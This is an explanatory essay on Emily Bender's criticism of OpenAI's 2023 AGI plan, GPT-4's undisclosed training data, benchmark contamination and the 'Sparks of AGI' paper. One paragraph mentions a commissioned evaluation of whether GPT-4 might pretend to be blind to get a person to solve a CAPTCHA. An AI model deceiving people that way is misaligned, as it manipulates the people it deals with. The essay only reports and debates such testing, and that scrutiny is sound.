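# Emily M. Bender's criticism of GPT-4, the "Sparks of AGI" paper and OpenAI's AGI plans

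## Emily Bender and OpenAI's February 2023 plan for AGI

Emily M. Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington who studies how computers process human language. Between February and April 2023 she criticised three documents about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses this disputed term for AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The first document was OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, posted on 24 February. Bender thought the company was passing off its products as steps towards something that did not exist. OpenAI's technical report on its model GPT-4 followed in March, and she objected that OpenAI kept the training data secret. Later that month a Microsoft Research team published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which described GPT-4 as an early form of AGI. Bender argued that the team had no sound definition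 of intelligence and had not shown that its tests measured it.

GPT-4, like the model inside ChatGPT, is a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its makers train it on a huge collection of writing, called the training data. During training, the program predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage and compares its prediction with the real one. The training process then slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model to improve its predictions for similar passages. After enough rounds, the model can continue almost any text, including a question, by predicting one word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

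A model learns the patterns of that writing, so it matters who wrote it. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender for New York magazine, wrote that ChatGPT's data is commonly believed to consist of most or all of Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and a mass of other web text to which white people, men and the wealthy contributed more than their share. Companies clean such collections, often with a list of about 400 offensive words, but a filter for sexual words also removes what people write about sex within their own communities.

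Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A good score can be misleading if the questions or their answers were in the training data, because the model may be reproducing text it has stored. It can also be misleading if the test measures something in people that it does not measure in a program.

### What Bender had argued before

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, with adjunct posts in computer science and the Information School. She earned her doctorate at Stanford in 2000, worked on grammar engineering for a start-up, joined Washington in 2003 and launched its master's programme in computational linguistics in 2005. According to Weil, she starts from the view that language consists of "people speaking to each other, working together to achieve a joint understanding". Many of her colleagues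 in language technology do not share this view. She had also disputed the phrase "artificial intelligence" for years before the OpenAI post, asking which of psychology's several definitions of intelligence its users meant.

Bender's best-known argument comes from "Climbing towards NLU" (natural-language understanding), a 2020 paper she wrote with the linguist Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A hyperintelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer. O then cuts in and impersonates B, and A doesn't notice at first. Later, A writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. O cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

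In lecture slides on the story, Bender explains that O could observe only forms, the strings of signals. To learn what the forms mean, O would have to connect them to what speakers are trying to communicate, which would require access to the outside world, where it could guess at speakers' intentions and test its guesses. Any sense A found in O's earlier messages came from A. Bender illustrates the failure with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when given the plea about the bear and the stick. A later variant of the thought experiment is set in the National Library of Thailand, where a person who reads no Thai has to learn the language from Thai text alone.

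Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, rejects the first premise. He told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world is a "narrow position". He favours a distributional account, in which describing the contexts where a word occurs amounts to describing its meaning. On that view, a model trained on text has access to meaning. Manning also conceded that he found meaning hard to define, and Weil notes that he has a stake in a venture fund that invests in AI. The disagreement is about what the word "meaning" covers, and no experiment with an LLM will settle that by itself.

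The bear scene also includes a claim about performance, that a system without meaning will break down when something new comes up. This claim can be tested, and current chatbots are evidence against it, because they give usable advice to someone who has a stick and is facing a bear. A defender can fairly reply that the octopus had only two people's small talk to learn from, while an LLM's training data includes a great deal of writing about bears. But if the octopus fails for lack of data, its failure no longer shows that it lacks meaning. The remaining claim, that the reader supplies the meaning, is compatible with very capable machines.

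The second paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, brought together existing criticisms that LLMs absorb biases from their data, use datasets so large that they are nearly impossible to inspect, harm the climate, and lock in the language of the past. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Google first approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to remove their names from it. Gebru refused and lost her job in December 2020, and Mitchell lost hers two months later. Both believe Google was retaliating.

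The phrase "stochastic parrot" became better known than the paper. On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender did not find it funny. She told Weil that people who want to believe that the models are intelligent will take themselves as the reference point and "devalue that to match what the language model can do". So she and Altman were already at odds when the AGI post appeared.

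### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI starts from its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and argues that the possible gains are too great for society to give up AGI permanently. The post's main proposal is gradual deployment, in which OpenAI would release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, so that people and governments have time to adapt "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI argues that planning "in a vacuum" would not work because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong, and that a company that held everything back until the end would have only one chance to get it right.

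OpenAI's commitments vary in firmness. It thinks it "important" that companies like itself submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promises details later in the year. It says that review before training starts, and an agreed limit on how fast the computing power behind new models grows, "may be important" at some point. It also says governments should have insight into the largest training runs. OpenAI cites its own structure as well, including a cap on investors' returns, a nonprofit board that can override commercial interests, and a charter clause about helping other projects instead of racing them late in AGI development. It acknowledges that some people in the field think the dangers are fictitious, but says it will "operate as if these risks are existential".

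### The thread

Bender replied on Twitter, quoting the post and commenting on it. "From the get-go this is just gross," she wrote, in a passage that VentureBeat and Futurism both quoted. "They think they are really in the business of developing/shaping 'AGI.'" She added that they thought they were "positioned to decide what 'benefits all of humanity.'" Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the LLM approach, agreed with her in "smelling delusions of grandeur at OpenAI".

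People argued about Bender's tone, as they had before. Weil observes that a woman in a male field who publicly disputes the term "artificial intelligence" can expect people to call her a scold. When colleagues praised Bender for pushing back, she wrote to them, "I mean, what's tenure for, after all?" She meant that a professor with a secure job can say things that people inside the companies cannot. Still, "gross" only expresses her judgment, and the claims around it need their own support.

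The post supports Bender's criticism about who decides less than her tweet implies. OpenAI writes that humanity should determine its own future, asks for public consultation on major decisions, and hopes that the world's institutions will one day agree on the limits of AI use. In the meantime, though, OpenAI chooses what to release, sets the defaults, and alone judges when the balance of benefit and harm has shifted far enough to change course. The check it offers is its nonprofit board. In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees published *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose a restructuring that would have moved control of AGI from the nonprofit to a for-profit enterprise. Unlike Bender, the signatories take the prospect of AGI seriously, but they shared her worry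 about who would be in charge.

Bender also criticized the post's grammar, arguing that it performs a "rhetorical sleight of hand" by introducing AGI as a hypothesis and immediately treating it as "something that has 'potential'". The post does follow that order. One sentence starts "If AGI is successfully created", and the next starts "AGI has the potential to give everyone incredible new capabilities". It is less clear that this is a trick, since English speakers talk this way about things that do not exist yet (a fusion plant has the potential to power a city), and a few lines later OpenAI allows that its progress "could hit a wall". Futurism's own summary, that Altman ends by calling AGI unpreventable, is less precise than anything in Bender's quoted words. The relevant sentence is near the top of the post, where OpenAI says only that society cannot and should not stop AGI's development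 "forever", and the post later discusses slowing down at critical moments.

Other sentences support her charge better. "As our systems get closer to AGI" presupposes that they are getting closer. "The first AGI will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence" contains no "if". OpenAI also cites the move from GPT-3 to ChatGPT as an early example of the alignment work that AGI will need, treating a product already on sale as a step toward AGI without arguing that it is one. By January 2025, Altman had dropped the hedge from his own statements too. On *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the podcast Bender hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, the two criticized his assertion that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. They called it a "fantasy story" and asked who would enjoy the promised abundance.

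Bender's most direct reply to that assumption is "Your system isn't AGI, it isn't a step towards AGI". OpenAI did not say that it had AGI, so the dispute is over the second half, which Bender asserts without argument in the passages that Futurism quotes. Its support has to come from her octopus thought experiment, which does not establish it. Even if a system trained only on text learns no meaning, that rules it out as a step towards AGI only if AGI requires meaning in Bender's sense, and OpenAI's definition, "generally smarter than humans", is about what a system can do. Her argument also depends on the octopus having no access to the world, whereas engineers can connect a language model to cameras, instruments and people. In its February 2023 post, OpenAI likewise asserted that its models were a step towards AGI without showing that they were.

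Bender's thread is stronger on present harms. "There are harms NOW", she wrote, and named privacy, the theft of creative work, damage to the "information ecosystems" people rely on, and bias reproduced at scale. She saw the problem as "protecting individuals from corporate and government overreach" by organisations that use "AI" to cut costs or dodge accountability, rather than regulating a future AGI. Of these harms, OpenAI discusses only bias in its post, and it does so in the future tense, writing that society "will face" questions about how to combat it.

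OpenAI treats releasing products as the way to make AI safe, because everyone learns from their release. Bender thinks release is how the harm happens, and that an organisation that cared about benefiting humanity "wouldn't be developing/disseminating tech that does those things". Her inference is too quick, because OpenAI could care and still judge that the benefits outweigh the damage, and it says explicitly that it expects more use of AI to do good. But in the post OpenAI doesn't weigh present harms against present benefits, and the large benefits it describes lie in a future that Bender thinks is imaginary.

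She was also suspicious of warnings of disaster. In a November 2023 Mastodon thread, Bender mocked as "pearl-clutching" a test OpenAI had commissioned on whether GPT-4 might pretend to be blind to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). *Media*, Bender's list of her articles and interviews, includes an August 2023 piece with Hanna under a title that calls for focusing on real harm "over the End-of-Humanity Hype".

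### A critic who expects AGI

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among people who worry about AI catastrophe, criticized the same post in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his site Astral Codex Ten. Unlike Bender, he does not dispute the premise that AGI is coming. He compares the post to an imagined statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, while it keeps pumping oil.

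Alexander objected that even a harmless chatbot speeds up the whole field, leaving less time to learn how to control dangerous systems. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought that was an overreaction, but taken at face value, it cut the time for safety research from twenty years to eight. He also didn't think OpenAI was following its own advice to release systems gradually, which he took to mean waiting after each release until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, with GPT-4 soon to come.

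Alexander, unlike Bender, then builds the best case he can for OpenAI's haste. Careful companies may need a lead now so that they can slow down later, when safety research on stronger models will be worth more. Using up the easy improvements early might leave fewer sudden jumps for a future AI to find. An early, limited accident might also frighten governments into acting in time. He doubts all three arguments, noting that rivals had caught up with OpenAI within months of each advance and that the safety researchers he spoke to already had more than enough to study. He also passes on a theory from the writer Brian Chau, close to Bender's own view, that a company which calls itself dangerous is advertising how powerful its products are. Alexander could not decide whether this was too cynical.

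The two critics want different things from OpenAI. Bender would still object if every promised audit took place, because she thinks the audits would look for imaginary dangers from AGI while the actual damage continued. Alexander would welcome the audits, and he advises his readers to thank OpenAI and hold it to its word. Altman had sought views like Alexander's before the plan was published, sharing a draft with Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Soares published his notes on the draft as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

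Alexander comes close to Bender's position on one point, though for different reasons. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI first, and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Alexander asks who decides what AGI means. The phrase "generally smarter than humans" does not specify which tasks count or which humans to compare with, so OpenAI could deny that the trigger had been reached for as long as it liked.

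## The GPT-4 report and the undisclosed training data

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eighteen days after posting its plan for AGI. Most of the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) deals with test results and risks, and only a few sentences cover how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual design for language models. OpenAI trained it on "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from other companies, then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. The report contains "no further details" about the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power used, "dataset construction, training method, or similar".

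OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with outside parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The secrecy also limits what other researchers can do with the results OpenAI published. The company had predicted how well GPT-4 would do at next-word prediction by extrapolating from much smaller models, and it published the curve. But the graph doesn't show how much computing power GPT-4 used, because OpenAI set that amount to 1 on the axis.

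### What Bender wanted documented

Bender responded the same day in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. She wrote that people need thorough documentation of the dataset and the finished model before they can understand its biases and other harms, reduce them, or judge whether the model suits a given use. She accused OpenAI of "wilfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies" while claiming to work for humanity's benefit.

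On 15 March Bender listed four things OpenAI had not disclosed: the training data, the carbon footprint, the architecture and the training method. The list is fair, although OpenAI had named the general type of architecture and the two main stages of training. In the same thread she used baby talk ("vewwy carefuwwy") to mock OpenAI's page and a half on tests for long-term planning, but her complaint about the data does not depend on whether those tests were silly.

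Methods for documenting data already existed. In 2018 Bender and her colleague Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a short account to accompany any language dataset. It records why the compilers chose the texts, which language varieties they contain, who the speakers or writers were, and who labelled the material. Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" for datasets in the same year, and Mitchell and colleagues followed with "model cards", which report how well a system works for different groups of people. A developer can fill in any of these forms without publishing the texts.

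OpenAI did publish a system card, a companion document on GPT-4's risks. On their podcast, Hanna and Bender compared it unfavourably with model cards. Hanna thought it gave "a real facade of documentation", and Bender pointed out that it didn't describe the training data either. Later that year, Bender complained that the system card's account of an outside test left out the inputs and experimental settings.

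Bender suggested that secrecy makes claims about AGI easier to believe, and GPT-4's chess helps to show why. In December 2023, in a paper on another subject, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4's training data included chess games, written out move by move, and only those by players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about LLMs, thought this explained why OpenAI's models could play chess when other companies' models could not. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 predicts internet text might have taken its chess as a sign of general reasoning. Training on these games doesn't prove that the model merely copies, since most chess games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded. But it does make it more likely that GPT-4 learned chess from many selected examples, which is less surprising than learning it from ordinary prose.

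### OpenAI's defence

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He gave Fortune the same answer in Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe …’*, saying that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become a stronger reason as models became capable of doing great harm. He also said "Flat out, we were wrong" about the approach OpenAI's founders took in 2015, when they promised to "freely collaborate" with others.

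Sutskever's safety argument is strongest for the model itself and the methods for building it, because someone who had them could make a dangerous system. It is weaker for a data statement, which would tell a rival or a criminal much less. Some of what Bender wanted overlaps with trade secrets. For example, an exact carbon footprint would help competitors estimate the computing power used. Sutskever also granted that there was "merit" in letting more people study the models, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this reason.

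Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, suspected another motive. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) found it hard to believe that competition and safety were the only reasons, because hiding the data also makes it harder for people to sue over the use of their work. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators. When Vincent asked about legal liability, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology", and he did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish a motive. The financial risk was real, though. OpenAI's rival Anthropic later settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion.

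Schmidt's main argument was close to Bender's. OpenAI had chosen web pages for GPT-2 based on what Reddit users voted up, and he found a lot of awful material in a public reconstruction of that collection. He told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow. People who know what is missing from a model's data have some idea where it will fail.

Gary Marcus also objected to the secrecy on scientific grounds. He wrote in March 2023 that Coca-Cola may keep its formula secret, but that he would not give the company scientific credit for advances nobody outside it could examine. He thought the claim that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence could not be seriously tested because "the scientific community has no access to the training data".

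### How hidden data can inflate a score

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test. Some share of the questions, *c*, was in its training data together with the answers, and the model gets all of those right. They contribute *c* to its score, so the other 0.8 − *c* must come from questions it had not seen, which make up 1 − *c* of the test. Its score on unseen questions is therefore

(0.8 − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

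If *c* is 0, the model scores 80% on unseen questions. If *c* is 0.5, it has memorized 50 of the 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 50 correctly, or 60%. If *c* is 0.8, it scores 0% on unseen questions. The published result is the same in all three cases, so a reader who doesn't know *c* cannot tell them apart.

The example assumes perfect recall, which is the worst case. If the model gets only 80% of the leaked questions right, it must also get 80% of the others right, whatever *c* is. So the number of leaked questions and how much the leak helped both matter, and OpenAI tried to measure them.

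OpenAI first removed spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training data. It then picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question, or used the whole question if it was shorter. If any of these appeared in the training data, it marked the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the exam score without the marked questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

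The share of marked questions ranged from none on the bar exam to 100% on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which had only two questions. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, it was 39%. These are some of the multiple-choice results with the most overlap:

| Exam | Questions marked | Score on marked questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 82% | 76% | 60% |
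| AP US History | 64% | 94% | 100% |
| AP English Language | 53% | 58% | 48% |
| LSAT | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 71% | 88% |

GPT-4 did better on the marked questions in the two English exams and worse on them in the other three. Across all the exams, OpenAI found that removing marked questions lowered scores about as often as it raised them, and concluded that contamination had very little effect. OpenAI also marked 25% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. If GPT-4 had solved all of those from memory, its overall score of 67% would have meant a score of 56% on the rest. It scored about 66% on the rest.

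This is evidence against the worst case, as long as OpenAI sorted the questions correctly. A question that had leaked in slightly different wording would have landed in the "clean" group. Both groups would then contain questions the model had seen, and comparing them would reveal little. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. It also searched only for the questions and their accompanying text, not the answers, so a match did not show that GPT-4 had seen the solution. This may be why GPT-4 had no advantage on the marked LSAT questions. OpenAI did not check the much smaller dataset from the later stage of training, which it thought unlikely to contain any particular question.

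Taking only three samples also causes misses. If half of a question's 50-character stretches appear in the training data, three random picks will all miss about one time in eight. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) called the method "superficial and sloppy" because it would overlook an exam problem whose names and numbers had been changed. They preferred to measure how similar two texts are, but conceded that there is no objective cutoff for too much similarity.

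OpenAI's method was not unusual for the time. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), the developers of GPT-3 searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the test questions and the training data. Google's researchers marked a test question as contaminated for their model PaLM if at least 70% of its eight-word runs occurred in the training data. Both teams also found that contamination had mostly small effects. Only the developer can run such checks while the training data stays secret.

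Readers also depend on the developer to report its own mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left those results out. It had deliberately included practice problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and warned readers to interpret the 92% score accordingly. OpenAI deserves credit for both admissions. But every BIG-bench file contained a marker string so that developers could filter it out, and that precaution had failed.

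### Testing with new questions

Outsiders can test a model without knowing what is in its training data if they use questions written after its training ended, because those questions cannot be in the data.

The programmer Horace He tried this within days of GPT-4's release, using problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. When they then tested it on problems from around the cutoff, it regularly solved easy ones dated before 5 September 2021 and failed every one dated after 12 September. When they gave it only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

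A few dozen problems is a small sample, and new problems might be harder. To address this, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and accounted for their difficulty ratings. They also counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared there more often, but only for those from before the cutoff. Memorised solutions explain this pattern, whereas difficulty alone does not.

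These findings support Bender's suspicion about the data, but they do not show that OpenAI published an inflated Codeforces result, because OpenAI had used ten recent contests and reported a rating below the 5th percentile of human competitors. Outsiders found the contamination without seeing any of the training data, so Marcus went too far in saying that nobody could seriously test the claims. The same method can also show that a model does solve new problems.

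The method has limits. It requires the developer to give an accurate cutoff date, and OpenAI said that GPT-4 had seen a small amount of later material. New exam questions also often resemble old ones, so a model may need less reasoning than a person would to answer them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, cited by Marcus, pointed out that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so a question might no longer be new once a researcher had put it to the model.

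*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reported suspected contamination in the Java and Scala results of GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4. The share of Java programming tasks the model solved fell from 52.0% for tasks from before its training cutoff to 32.8% for later ones. In Scala, it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Results in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less published code, were low throughout and did not fall, although low scores also left less room for a drop.

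But a gap between one model's results on old and new problems does not mean that its successors can only repeat memorised answers. By 2024 OpenAI was reporting that its model o1 had reached the 89th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests, according to *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, for which the training data contained no solution to memorise.

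Testing a model on new questions therefore addresses much of the objection about capability. It does less to address Bender's first complaint, which was about bias and choosing the right use for a model. Researchers can look for bias in a model's output, but they have to guess where to look if they don't know whose writing the model was trained on.

### Disclosure by 2026

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act and a California law now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's law covers twelve categories of information, including the sources of the data, its intellectual-property status and any personal information in it (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

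These laws give Bender part of what she asked for. Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that they leave the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset undisclosed. Data statements were meant to record that kind of reasoning. A summary is also too coarse to settle a dispute about contamination. It might show that a developer used educational websites, but not how many questions from a particular exam were on them.

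Voluntary disclosure has got worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they make public. Its designers drew on Bender and Friedman's work, among other research, when they first chose what to measure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the drop may come from stricter criteria. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about, and none of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, the quantity *c* in the example above.

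Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score fell 14 points in a year. Among the six companies scored since 2023, OpenAI dropped from second place to the bottom two. It earned no points for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture. Sam Altman had conceded in January 2025 that the company was on the wrong side of history about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

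IBM, which lets anyone download its flagship model, scored 95, the highest result in the Index's history. A company can evidently document a commercial model in detail, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and does not compete directly with OpenAI. Letting people download a model doesn't guarantee good documentation, since the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba also do this and scored 32 and 26.

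Companies are also sharing more information privately, much as OpenAI offered in 2023 to give further details to selected third parties. Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that both voluntary commitments and recent laws are moving toward private disclosure. An auditor with private access could check a company's test for contamination, but other researchers would have to trust the auditor's report of the result.

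## The "Sparks" paper and what its tests measured

The Microsoft researchers who called GPT-4 an early form of AGI did not know what was in its training data either. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, was building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, so Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues had early access to the model. They worked with a text-only version that OpenAI was still developing. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, they posted a 154-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, without peer review.

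The "Sparks" paper argued that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system because it did well in fields as different as mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. Its performance was often close to human level and usually far ahead of the original ChatGPT's. The paper did not claim that GPT-4 could do everything a person can, or that it had goals of its own.

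### The experiments

Bubeck and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying mainly on benchmarks. They had to assume that GPT-4 had seen every public test, and they were also interested in open-ended work, which is hard to score against an answer key. So they made up new tasks, compared GPT-4's answers with ChatGPT's, and varied the tasks to see whether the ability held up. They considered this approach closer to psychology than to machine learning, and conceded that it was "somewhat subjective and informal" and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation.

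In the best-known experiment in the "Sparks" paper, the researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from typed coordinates. They repeated the request over about a month while OpenAI refined the model, and the drawings got better. To check that GPT-4 had not just memorised code, they altered one of its drawings, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. GPT-4 drew the horn on the head, showing that it could work out from the coordinates which shapes made up the head.

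In another experiment, the team adapted a test that psychologists use with young children, in which a girl hides a marble in a basket. They changed the setting so that GPT-4 could not rely on having read the original story. In their version, Alice puts a photo in one folder of a shared Dropbox, and Bob moves it to another without telling her. Asked where Alice would look, GPT-4 correctly chose the first folder, which requires keeping track of what Alice believes as well as where the file is.

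GPT-4 did badly at some much simpler tasks. When asked for the value of expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 without showing its working, it got only 58% right, even with single-digit numbers. When told to write out the steps, it got every answer right for numbers up to 40 and 90% right for numbers up to 200. It also struggled to write a short poem whose last line reversed the words of the first and still made sense, because that requires having the last line in mind while writing the first. "Sparks of AGI" concluded that GPT-4 could not plan ahead well, and suggested that a model that only predicts the next word might never do so. It also noted that GPT-4 had no long-term memory and did not keep learning after training.

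These experiments are informative, and the failures are as useful as the successes. But the team chose the tasks itself instead of sampling from a defined set of problems, and it judged many of the answers. Some tasks were also less new than they looked. One asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the proof is in many textbooks, so only the rhyming was new. Outsiders could not repeat the work either. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in May 2023 that Microsoft considered the public version of GPT-4 less powerful than the one its researchers had tested.

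### Construct validity

Bender first responded on Twitter on 23 March, mostly with mockery, comparing the paper to speculative fiction. She made her argument two weeks later in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, the 7 April episode of her podcast with Hanna, in which they discussed the paper's tests and followed up its definition of intelligence (Bender and Hanna, 2023). She said that she had not read all 154 pages and would not waste her time on the long stretches of GPT-4 output. That output is the evidence for the individual experiments, so skipping it would make them much harder to judge, but her main objection depends on it much less. She called the paper "failed science" because it lacked construct validity, meaning that the team had not shown that their tests measured intelligence in a language model.

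She explained the idea with the bar exam, which American states use to decide who may practise law. Lawyers do not answer exam questions in their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor had also pointed out in March. The score is useful for humans because someone who can apply the law to 200 short cases has usually studied for years, and can probably also read a contract and notice when a client has left something out. Bender allowed that how well the exam works is debatable even for humans, but said that for LLMs "nobody has shown that it maps to anything valuable or interesting".

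A program might have the score without the other abilities. To find out, researchers would need evidence about programs, for example that models with higher bar scores also draft better contracts. Bender's objection is that the people making the claim have to provide this evidence, and in March 2023 they had not. This doesn't rule out that such a test could be valid for a machine.

OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of people taking a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez re-examined the figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) and found that it held roughly for people who sat the exam in February, many of whom were trying again after failing in July. He estimated these percentiles for other comparison groups:

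| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| People taking the exam in July | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez corrected the comparison between GPT-4's score and people's scores, which is a separate problem from the one Bender raised. Even if GPT-4 had beaten 90% of newly qualified lawyers, it would still have been unclear how well its score measured its ability to do their work.

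The Dropbox experiment has the same problem. Changing the story guards against memorised wording, but it doesn't show that the story tests an understanding of other minds when given to an LLM. In February 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5, an earlier model, by making small changes to stories like this that altered the right answer. In one story, a bag of popcorn was labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly predicted that a person who couldn't see inside would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. His result doesn't necessarily apply to GPT-4, but it shows that a model can pass the standard version for the wrong reason.

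Bender had worked on the general problem before, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). In it, Deborah Raji, Bender, Hanna and two colleagues compared AI benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but Grover, a puppet, finds rooms with oddly chosen themes and then a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues thought that ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, were also limited and somewhat arbitrary selections, but that researchers took high scores on them as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. They recommended testing systems for particular, well-described purposes instead.

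The breadth of the Microsoft team's tasks is good evidence that GPT-4 could do many different things, and better evidence than one benchmark would have been. It gives no estimate of how GPT-4 would do on tasks the team did not think of. A defender of the Sparks paper could answer that every test uses only some of the possible questions, and that schools still learn something about a pupil's arithmetic from twenty. But those twenty can represent the rest because everyone knows roughly which problems count as school arithmetic, and nobody has a comparable list for "general intelligence".

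Many other LLM tests share this problem. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning, that their designers had not clearly defined, and only 16% of the 445 used statistical tests to compare models.

### The 1994 editorial

Bender found her second objection by looking up a citation. The Sparks paper's introduction took its definition of intelligence from Gottfredson's editorial *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, which the Microsoft team said "a group of 52 psychologists" had signed. Gottfredson described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. The team organised its experiments around that list.

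The Wall Street Journal had published the statement in December 1994, during the row over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about IQ and American society. Bender at first hoped she had found psychologists objecting to the book, but the signatories declared that intelligence tests were not biased against Black Americans and that some racial groups had higher average IQ scores than others. They wrote that there was no definitive explanation for the difference. Bender called this "flat out racism".

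Gottfredson's statement was also a weaker authority than the Sparks paper suggested. She had invited 131 researchers to sign; 48 refused and 31 did not respond. The signatories included an ecologist and an anthropologist. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association who had refused to sign, counted only ten measurement experts among the signatories. But only seven of those who refused told Gottfredson that the statement did not represent the mainstream.

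Bender went on to say that if you scratch an AI practitioner "you find a racist", but a citation in one paper cannot support that claim. Hanna offered a more plausible explanation, that computer scientists borrow whatever looks quantifiable from a neighbouring field because it is convenient, without necessarily sharing the assumptions behind it.

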